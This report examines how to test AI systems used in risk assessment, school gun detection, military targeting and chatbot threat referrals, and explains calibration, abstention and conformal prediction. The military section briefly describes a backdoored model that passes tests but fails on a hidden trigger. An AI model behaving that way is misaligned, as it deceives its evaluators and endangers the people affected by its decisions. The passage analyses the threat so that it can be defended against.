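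*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, shows why bias matters. Experts and language models both assessed invented case descriptions using the HCR-20V3, a guide that structures a professional's judgment of violence risk around 20 factors. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but consistently gave higher overall risk scores. They put more emphasis on a person's history, while the experts gave more weight to recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation.

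The study cannot show whether the experts were too lenient or the models too harsh, because the offenders were invented and have no outcomes to check. If the models were too harsh, their consistency would make things worse for offenders, because a second model would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on only one real case. The model used the TRAP-18, a guide for assessing people who might commit terrorism alone. The guide has eight warning behaviours, such as fixation on a cause or person, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The researchers gave the model a teaching guide and an anonymised case file of 2,850 words. Two trained people took 2.5 and 3 hours to code the same file, while the model took less than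 two minutes.

On the eight warning behaviours, the model and both expert coders agreed completely. On the ten characteristics, the two experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.58. The model's first set of codes had a kappa of 0.62 with one expert and 0.23 with the other, so its apparent accuracy depended heavily on which expert supplied the reference answers. The reference answers came from the first coder, who was also the study's lead author.

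When the researchers ran the case five more times, only two runs repeated the perfect result, giving the same eight warning behaviours as the people had. One run missed the fixation. Another wrongly reported, by the experts' standard, that the person had reached a point of last resort, where violence seems to be the only option left. The researchers had asked for a temperature of zero, which reduces randomness, but they asked in the text of the prompt, which does not normally change the setting.

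Acklin and colleagues call their work exploratory and leave it to later research to test whether the codes predict violence. They recommend that an evaluator code each case before running the model, and run the model several times. The person in their case had a severe paranoid psychosis and no ideological motive, so he was not the kind of person the TRAP-18 was designed to assess. One of the researchers owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it.

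### A gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland when Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera footage for objects that look like guns, flagged him. Company employees reviewed the alert and forwarded it, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

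| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalled about eight police cars and officers with guns pointed. He and three other students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

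Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to the inspector general, quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the message that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

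The software and the company's employees were wrong, and the three reviewers corrected them within two minutes. A test that ended with the reviewers' decision would have counted the case as a success. The failure came from sending the alert to 15 people, most of whom had no role in deciding, and from a cancellation that was easy to miss. Only a drill that followed a false alert from the camera to the police could have caught this in advance.

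People can easily misread a false alarm rate. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's employees filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the original flags justified a call. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects worth inspecting. Forwarding those may have been right even though nobody needed the police.

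According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. One wrong answer cannot show that such scores are unreliable, but a score can be badly misleading if it ignores the base rate. Suppose a system learns from images of which half show guns. A score of 90% then means that the evidence favours a gun by nine to one. If only one in 10,000 of the objects it examines at a school is a gun, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9 in 10,000. (Omnilert may calculate its scores differently.)

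None of these figures shows how many guns the system misses. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that the system was running and failed to detect the attacker's handgun. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has ruled on those claims. A district could measure the limits on detection itself by having staff carry replica guns past its cameras at different distances and in different light.

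Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software analyzes objects and does not consider race or gender. That is evidence about the design, but software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if an object is harder to make out against darker skin. Comparing false alarm rates across groups would be a better test for bias.

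### Military systems

Military decision-support systems spread before outsiders could judge their accuracy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven, the American targeting software, had 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it. Its best-known result is that a team of twenty did work that once took two thousand, but this does not show how many of the targets were correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that classification limits their analysis of systems in use. Experiments on soldiers and cadets measure how they respond to advice rather than how accurate the advice is.

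Even a tester with full access would struggle to establish the correct answers. A strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building, and if an analyst removes a name from a list, the military may never learn whether the system was right about that person. The mistakes that become public are probably not typical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two from before these systems, the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Embassies and hospitals have people who can tell the world what happened, but a family in a wrongly identified house may not be believed.

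Enemies also try to defeat the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an enemy could feed it false sensor data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when a particular trigger appears. Even ten thousand successful test cases would not reveal the tampering if none of them contained the trigger. Medicine differs in this respect because diseases do not deliberately try to defeat a test.

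The United States has no shared standard for testing such systems. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy, but not software that recommends targets to a person. A law for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. In the meantime, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more funding for tests, including simulated exercises under time pressure.

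They also propose standards that would require any system the Pentagon buys to resist manipulation and reliably follow its commanders' intent. The standards could also require the system to produce a readable, accurate record of how it reached its answer and to flag where its reasoning is hard to interpret. These requirements would help investigators after a mistake. But a system could satisfy all of them and still mistake a school for a barracks, since none sets a maximum error rate. A buyer would also need to know how often the system recommends a wrong target and how often it misses a real one, preferably measured on cases that neither the vendor nor the enemy has seen.

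### Referrals from chatbots to the police

Chatbot companies now assess threats too, because some users describe violent plans. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish such plans from fiction, news and anger. When software flags a conversation, trained staff review it. If the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies police.

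OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. In its announcement, it linked to two news stories but did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how many conversations staff had reviewed, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

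In one of those cases, police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked context that might have made the messages look more or less serious. Two arrests out of more than 200 referrals cannot show how the rest turned out, especially when the company chose which two to mention.

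The number of missed threats is even less clear. A tiny team reviewing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. OpenAI could estimate how many threats its software misses by having staff read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. But real threats are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous, and reading it would invade the privacy of many harmless people. Testing the software on staged conversations would be less intrusive, but they may not resemble what dangerous people write.

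OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but this count doesn't include warnings that the company chose to send. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that it has not committed to particular measures. The most useful measures would be the number of conversations at each stage, from automated flag to staff review to referral, and what police found.

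*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic has reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so. With so few cases, outsiders could learn very little about Anthropic's error rate even if they knew everything that happened afterwards. If Anthropic published a threshold, they could at least test whether reviewers apply it consistently to the same invented conversations.

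## Can an AI system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

AI systems can often tell when they are likely to be wrong, but not reliably. Many give higher confidence figures for their right answers than for their wrong ones. These figures tend to be too high, though, and a system's figures can be accurate for one kind of question and badly off for another.

Confidence is the probability a system gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right. If users could believe it, they would know where to spend their effort. An analyst who cannot investigate every name on a list, for example, could investigate the ones the system was unsure about. A developer could also make the system abstain when its confidence is low, which means that it declines to answer or hands the case to a person. (Whether people respond sensibly to a confidence figure on a screen is a separate matter.)

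### Where confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most practical method because it works with any chatbot and needs no special access. But the model generates the figure as text, just as it generates the answer, and there is no guarantee that answers given with higher confidence are more accurate.

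Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence in its answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B, the measure is the probability it gave to B. This method needs access to the probabilities, which users don't normally see and companies often withhold. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could use them in *I-CALM* with one of Meta's Llama models, but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The method also works better for short answers than long ones, because a model can word the same advice in many ways and the probability is split among those wordings.

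Testers can also ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score, so nine matching answers out of ten give 90%. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. The method can also understate confidence, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out. A model that names a different suitable painkiller each time may look unsure even though every answer is right.

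Comparing different models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but it requires at least two good models. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Answering the Wrong Question* that models' errors may be correlated, in which case agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

One model can also question another. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered graduate-level science questions and broke its reasoning into a few claims, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the weakest one. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without Sonnet having to change them. Those answers were right 84.2% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. But a checker has to know enough about the subject to recognise a bad argument. With weaker pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam,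 a harder test, accepted answers were sometimes no more likely to be right than the others, or even less likely.

All of these methods have trouble with long answers, where one confidence figure can cover both true and false statements. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits an answer into separate claims and gives each its own figure. A lawyer could then check the one doubtful citation in a memo. The method made confidence figures more accurate on ordinary factual questions, but it had trouble with questions that contain a false premise, which a confused client is likely to ask.

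### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Confidence discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Confidence can have either property without the other, so testers need more than one measure.

Suppose a system answers $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them:

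$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score could reflect a problem with either or both.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

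$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average confidence and $\bar y_b$ the share that are right. The result depends somewhat on how the tester draws the bins.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

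$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence does not help tell them apart.

Consider three invented tools, each right in the same 80 of 100 cases.

| Tool | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every case | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
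| B | 95% on 80 cases (76 right), 20% on 20 cases (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| C | 99% on the same 80 cases as B, 90% on the other 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.875 |

Tools A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B shows which answers to check. A user who checks B's 20 low-confidence answers will examine 16 of its 20 errors. With A, the user would have to pick 20 answers at random, which would include four errors on average.

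B's AUROC, calculated from the same counts, is 0.875. B gives high confidence to 95% of its right answers and low confidence to 80% of its wrong ones, so a right answer ranks above a wrong one with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The two tie with probability 0.23, and a tie counts as half, which adds 0.115.

Tool C ranks its answers exactly as B does, but its figures are far too high. This fault is easier to repair than A's. A developer with a record of past answers could relabel C's 90% as 20% and its 99% as 95%, and C's figures would then match B's. Relabelling could not improve A, because A gives every case the same figure.

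Real tools can resemble A. Senoglu and colleagues tested SteerConf on a set of medical images and found a calibration error of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. Their own training method had a worse calibration error, 0.184, but a much better AUROC, 0.926. Most of SteerConf's confidence figures were close to the average accuracy. If a developer published only the calibration errors, SteerConf would look like the better choice for a radiologist deciding which images to look at again.

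### Results from ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a study from July. The models had to give a probability with each answer, and each model took the test three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

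Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst, at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

Nobody would want advice from a random guesser, even an honest one, so a more useful comparison is with a model that always states its own average accuracy, $a$, as Tool A does. Its Brier score would be $a(1-a)$. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the guesser. But it was right 67.3% of the time, and always stating 67.3% confidence would have given it a worse score of 0.220, so its confidence did carry some information. Of the two leading models, Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and Claude 76.0%, so constant confidence would have given them 0.143 and 0.182. Their actual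 scores were the same, so Claude improved more on its constant-confidence score, which means that it was better at judging which of its answers were right.

The test has limits. One person wrote all the questions, and none of them resembles a request for medical or legal advice. The questions are also private, so outsiders cannot examine them. The human comparison (0.105) comes from a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The models tested were current in the first half of 2026, and newer ones have since come out.

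Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, studied a wider variety of tasks and found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The models' confidence therefore fell too little as the questions got harder. This matters for advice because users most need a warning on hard questions.

### What a stated figure measures

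Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence more closely reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer than how likely the answer is to be right. But a user who reads "90% sure" will probably take it as a 90% chance that the answer is right.

In that study, from June, models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they gave their ratings. If the ratings were simply estimates of correctness, they should have predicted the choice about as well as they predicted whether the answer was right.

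Across four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, numerical ratings predicted the choice much better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically about 0.20 higher. Token probabilities showed almost no such gap. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings.

If a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes some threshold, its confidence could predict that choice well even if it only reflects an estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested whether this explained the result by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but barely predicted whether it was right. The gap between how well confidence predicts commitment and how well it predicts correctness also appeared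 in four reasoning models, though all eight models are now fairly old.

Confidence figures from different models are also hard to compare. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match answers to their writers' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average confidence of 88 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 62, but neither was more confident when it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when right, and only slightly. The task is unusual, but these results are a reason not to simply believe the more confident of two chatbots asked the same question.

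### Newer models

How well an AI system can judge its own accuracy can vary considerably from task to task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.073, slightly worse than Claude Fable 5's 0.070. Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

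Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 open problems in geometry. The model estimated its chance of resolving each problem at 61.7% on average, but it resolved only 10.3%. The test was harsh because the model first selected problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Any forecaster that selects cases this way will include many whose chances it has overestimated. But people also act on the answers a system seems most confident about, so they too will encounter disproportionately many of its overestimates.

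Other results fall between these extremes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports calibration errors for more than 40 models on 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Early models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. The current leader is right 54.8% of the time with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up is right 46.5% of the time with an error of 20. Calibration has improved, but the most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated.

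### Medical and legal questions

In medicine, the better models are becoming hard to test for discrimination, because it can be measured only if they make errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) required at least five right and five wrong answers before calculating an AUROC. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes on the exam questions to qualify. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would make about five errors in 250 questions, and five errors give only a rough estimate. Microsoft-Decision-1, another model in the study, was badly overconfident (ECE 0.331) but had an AUROC of 0.811, much like Tool C.

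A model's confidence may be more useful for catching some kinds of mistake than others. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test of clinical diagnosis, models were more confident when they predicted "healthy" than when they predicted "sick". A doctor who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore tend to check patients the model had predicted were sick, and miss some sick patients it had predicted were healthy. The models included GPT-4o, which is rather old, so newer ones may not have this problem.

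Tests of a model's confidence on medical questions also usually supply all the relevant facts at the start. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that such tests don't measure how confidence changes as a patient reveals more. A model should be less sure after "I have a headache" than after a full history, but a test that always supplies the full history can't show whether the model's confidence differs in this way.

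The most worrying legal result comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), in which models chose the holding (what a court decided) that fitted a legal passage. The models were supposed to abstain when none of the options was correct, but GPT-6 Luna chose one anyway in 60% of these cases, with an average confidence of 91%. Its calibration error across all the questions was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two "decision models", which specialise in choosing among options. A legal research tool with this fault could confidently offer a lawyer the nearest case when it cannot find one on the point.

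Predicting how a court will rule is a different task, and models seem to be better at it. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by how likely the court was to find a violation, with an AUROC of 0.851. That figure measures how well the model separated cases with a violation from those without, not whether it could tell which of its predictions were wrong. A simple statistical model that counted words did about as well (0.831), so GPT-5.5's result may depend little on legal reasoning.

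### Why calibration may not carry over

Calibration describes a system on a particular set of cases. If the mix of cases changes, a well-calibrated system can become poorly calibrated even if the system stays the same.

Tool B was right on 76 of the 80 cases to which it gave 95% confidence. Suppose 72 of those were routine cases, of which it got 71 right, and eight were unusual ones, of which it got five right. If a specialist clinic adopts the tool and half of the high-confidence cases there are unusual, the tool's accuracy on high-confidence cases will be about 81%, halfway between its accuracy on routine cases (98.6%) and on unusual ones (62.5%), but the tool will still give them 95% confidence. The gun detector's 90% score could mislead for a similar reason.

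Senoglu and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its answers about medical images was less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. They trained MedGemma, a small model, with an existing method called ConfTuner. Its calibration error was 0.074 on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, 0.299 on a second dataset and 0.561 on a third, harder one. Their own method had lower errors on the second and third datasets, at 0.097 and 0.184. But on the third, its AUROC was 0.514, where 0.5 is chance, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Every other method they tried on that dataset also did about as well as chance.

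A user may learn more from knowing which questions a developer tested a model on than from knowing which model it was. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model accounted for 15%. On one kind of hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

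Calibration may also get worse over long conversations. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), this happens because models lose track of what the user said in the middle but remain just as confident. A patient who mentions an allergy and asks about a drug an hour later could get a confident answer that ignores it. The same paper states that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was the last for a major model to include calibration curves, so users cannot look up how well calibrated today's models are, even on their developers' own tests.

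### When a system should decline to answer

If a system's confidence estimates are good enough, it can withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. To measure the effect, a tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. A useful system's error rate falls as it answers fewer questions. Tool B's error rate is 20% if it answers everything and 5% if it answers only the 80 cases in which it has high confidence. Tool A's error rate stays at 20% however many answers the developer withholds, because nothing shows which ones are more likely to be wrong.

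Where to stop on this curve depends on costs. Let $C_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $C_a$ the cost of abstaining, such as the time and money for a visit to a doctor. With confidence $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$, so the system should answer when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an abstention. The threshold is then 90%. If an abstention costs one unit, the tools have very different total costs over 100 cases:

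| Tool | What it does at a 90% threshold | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Abstains on everything | 100 |
| B | Answers 80 cases, with 4 errors, and abstains on 20 | 60 |
| C | Answers everything, with 20 errors | 200 |

Tool C has the same discrimination as B but performs worst because the rule uses its inflated figures without correcting them. Even B should never answer if a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as an abstention, as in the earlier example of the missed emergency, because the threshold is then 98%.

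The downside of abstaining depends on what happens to the people the system turns away. A hospital tool can pass a scan to a radiologist within minutes, but a chatbot that tells someone with no doctor to see one may leave them to guess. The right confidence threshold for answering that person is therefore lower. The 20 cases that B declines also include four it would have got right, which someone else now has to handle.

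### Teaching models to abstain

Models guess partly because developers reward them for it. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) observes that most benchmarks score models this way. *KARL* (2026) found that training with simple right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Rewarding "I don't know" can restore abstention, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can trade accuracy against hallucination by adjusting that reward.

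Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried two approaches with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They used a scoring rule with a threshold $\tau$, under which a right answer gains $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and abstaining scores zero. With $\tau$ at 0.85, one error cancels out almost six right answers. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $\tau$.

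Training the model itself on these rewards did not consistently improve results. Adding a separate component that learned to predict whether the model's answers were right worked much better. The share of trivia questions the system answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, the system scored worse than one that always abstained, because the component had learned when to trust the model on only one kind of question.

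Zong and colleagues tried the simpler option of describing the rewards in the prompt. They told models that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, and added some general principles about honesty. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of a set of obscure factual questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, down from 53.3% when it answered nearly everything. A model that followed the incentive perfectly would have had an error rate below 30%, so GPT-5 mini was still too willing to answer. Withholding its least confident answers worked slightly better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini, but not for the other two models in the main experiment.

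Zong and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Its error rate fell to 22%, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. A low error rate on its own can therefore be misleading. To check for this, they made the models guess after each abstention, which shows how many of the withheld answers were wrong.

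Sometimes a model should abstain because the question is faulty, as when a tenant's question rests on a false belief about what the lease says. Gourabathina and colleagues look for such faults by giving a model only its own written reasoning and asking it to reconstruct the question. If the reconstruction differs from what the user asked, the model has probably answered a different question. Across four models and nine datasets, this method beat the best competing one in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers developed it partly because earlier work had found that reasoning models are worse than other models at abstaining.

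The newest models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports how models answer factual questions on subjects that include health and law. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions and no full answer to about 9%, so its hallucination rate was more than 50%.

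Neither number is enough alone. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, and a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Greater knowledge can also come with more guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than Fable 5 but also guessed more often when it lacked the answer, and the two effects cancelled out.

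### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated.

The common version works as follows. A hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and who were not in the model's training data. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the model was surprised. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest. In general, for $n$ past cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, it takes the score at position

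$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Suppose that score is 0.85. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 30% and a blood clot 10%, the system lists pneumonia and heart failure. The guarantee holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

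This argument requires new patients to resemble the old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If the hospital starts receiving a different kind of patient, the guarantee can fail, as ordinary calibration does.

Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. A system could include the true diagnosis for 98% of 900 patients with common illnesses and only 18% of 100 patients with rare ones, and reach 90% overall. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that coverage of a rare class can drop almost to zero while the overall guarantee holds. "90% guaranteed" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system has a 90% chance of including a particular patient's true diagnosis.

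The size of the sets matters as much as the coverage. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical signals from the womb to predict whether a birth would be premature. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes, which made them always correct but unhelpful. All the misses must therefore have come from the 27.3% of cases with a definite prediction. If coverage was 90%, about 37% of those predictions were wrong, far more than most doctors would expect from 90% coverage.

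Results on medical images can look better. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) tested software that outlines structures in artificial images. With a coverage target of 95%, the software achieved 95.3% and marked an average of 16.8% of the image as too uncertain to decide, mostly along boundaries, where a doctor could look more closely. With a target of 80%, it marked only 0.2%.

A chatbot's possible answers are harder to list than possible diagnoses. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds the set from repeated answers to the same question. If the right answer never comes up, the set cannot contain it, so the system sometimes has to abstain, and the guarantee changes to allow for that. Terven and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that limit how often a system releases a wrong answer. If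 the limit is five wrong answers per 100 questions and the system answers only 20 of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

Developers can protect rare cases by setting a separate threshold for each class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applied this method to software that checks whether identity photographs meet international standards. Ordinary thresholds, tuned on past photographs, did at least as well in practice, but only the separate conformal thresholds let the developer set in advance how many non-compliant photographs the system would catch. However, by the formula for $k$, 99% coverage of a class requires at least 99 past examples of it. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a hospital would need the records of about 99,000 patients to find 99 cases.

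## How is a user's reliance on advice measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by having people decide a case, showing them the AI's advice, and letting them decide again. Most measures count what changed between the two decisions, but they do so in different ways and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

### Deciding twice

The method comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. A participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they read the explanation. Finally, they predict again and rate their confidence again.

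The user's first decision, made before seeing the advice, matters because agreement alone doesn't show reliance. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the advice or may have reached the same diagnosis anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the first decision also matters ethically, because it is worse for an AI to talk someone out of a right answer than to fail to correct a wrong one.

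Researchers can add steps to separate the effects of different parts of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people solve visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) applied the method to chatbots by comparing people's decisions before and after a whole conversation.

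In real life, people often see the advice before they have formed an opinion. A concurrent design imitates this by showing the case and the advice together. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer it partly for its realism and partly because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. Deciding first may also make people think harder, and *Thinking Twice* (2026) proposes it as a way to improve decisions made with AI. A patient who asks a chatbot because they have no idea what is wrong has no first answer, so participants in two-step experiments, who answer before seeing the advice, probably resist it more than such a patient would.

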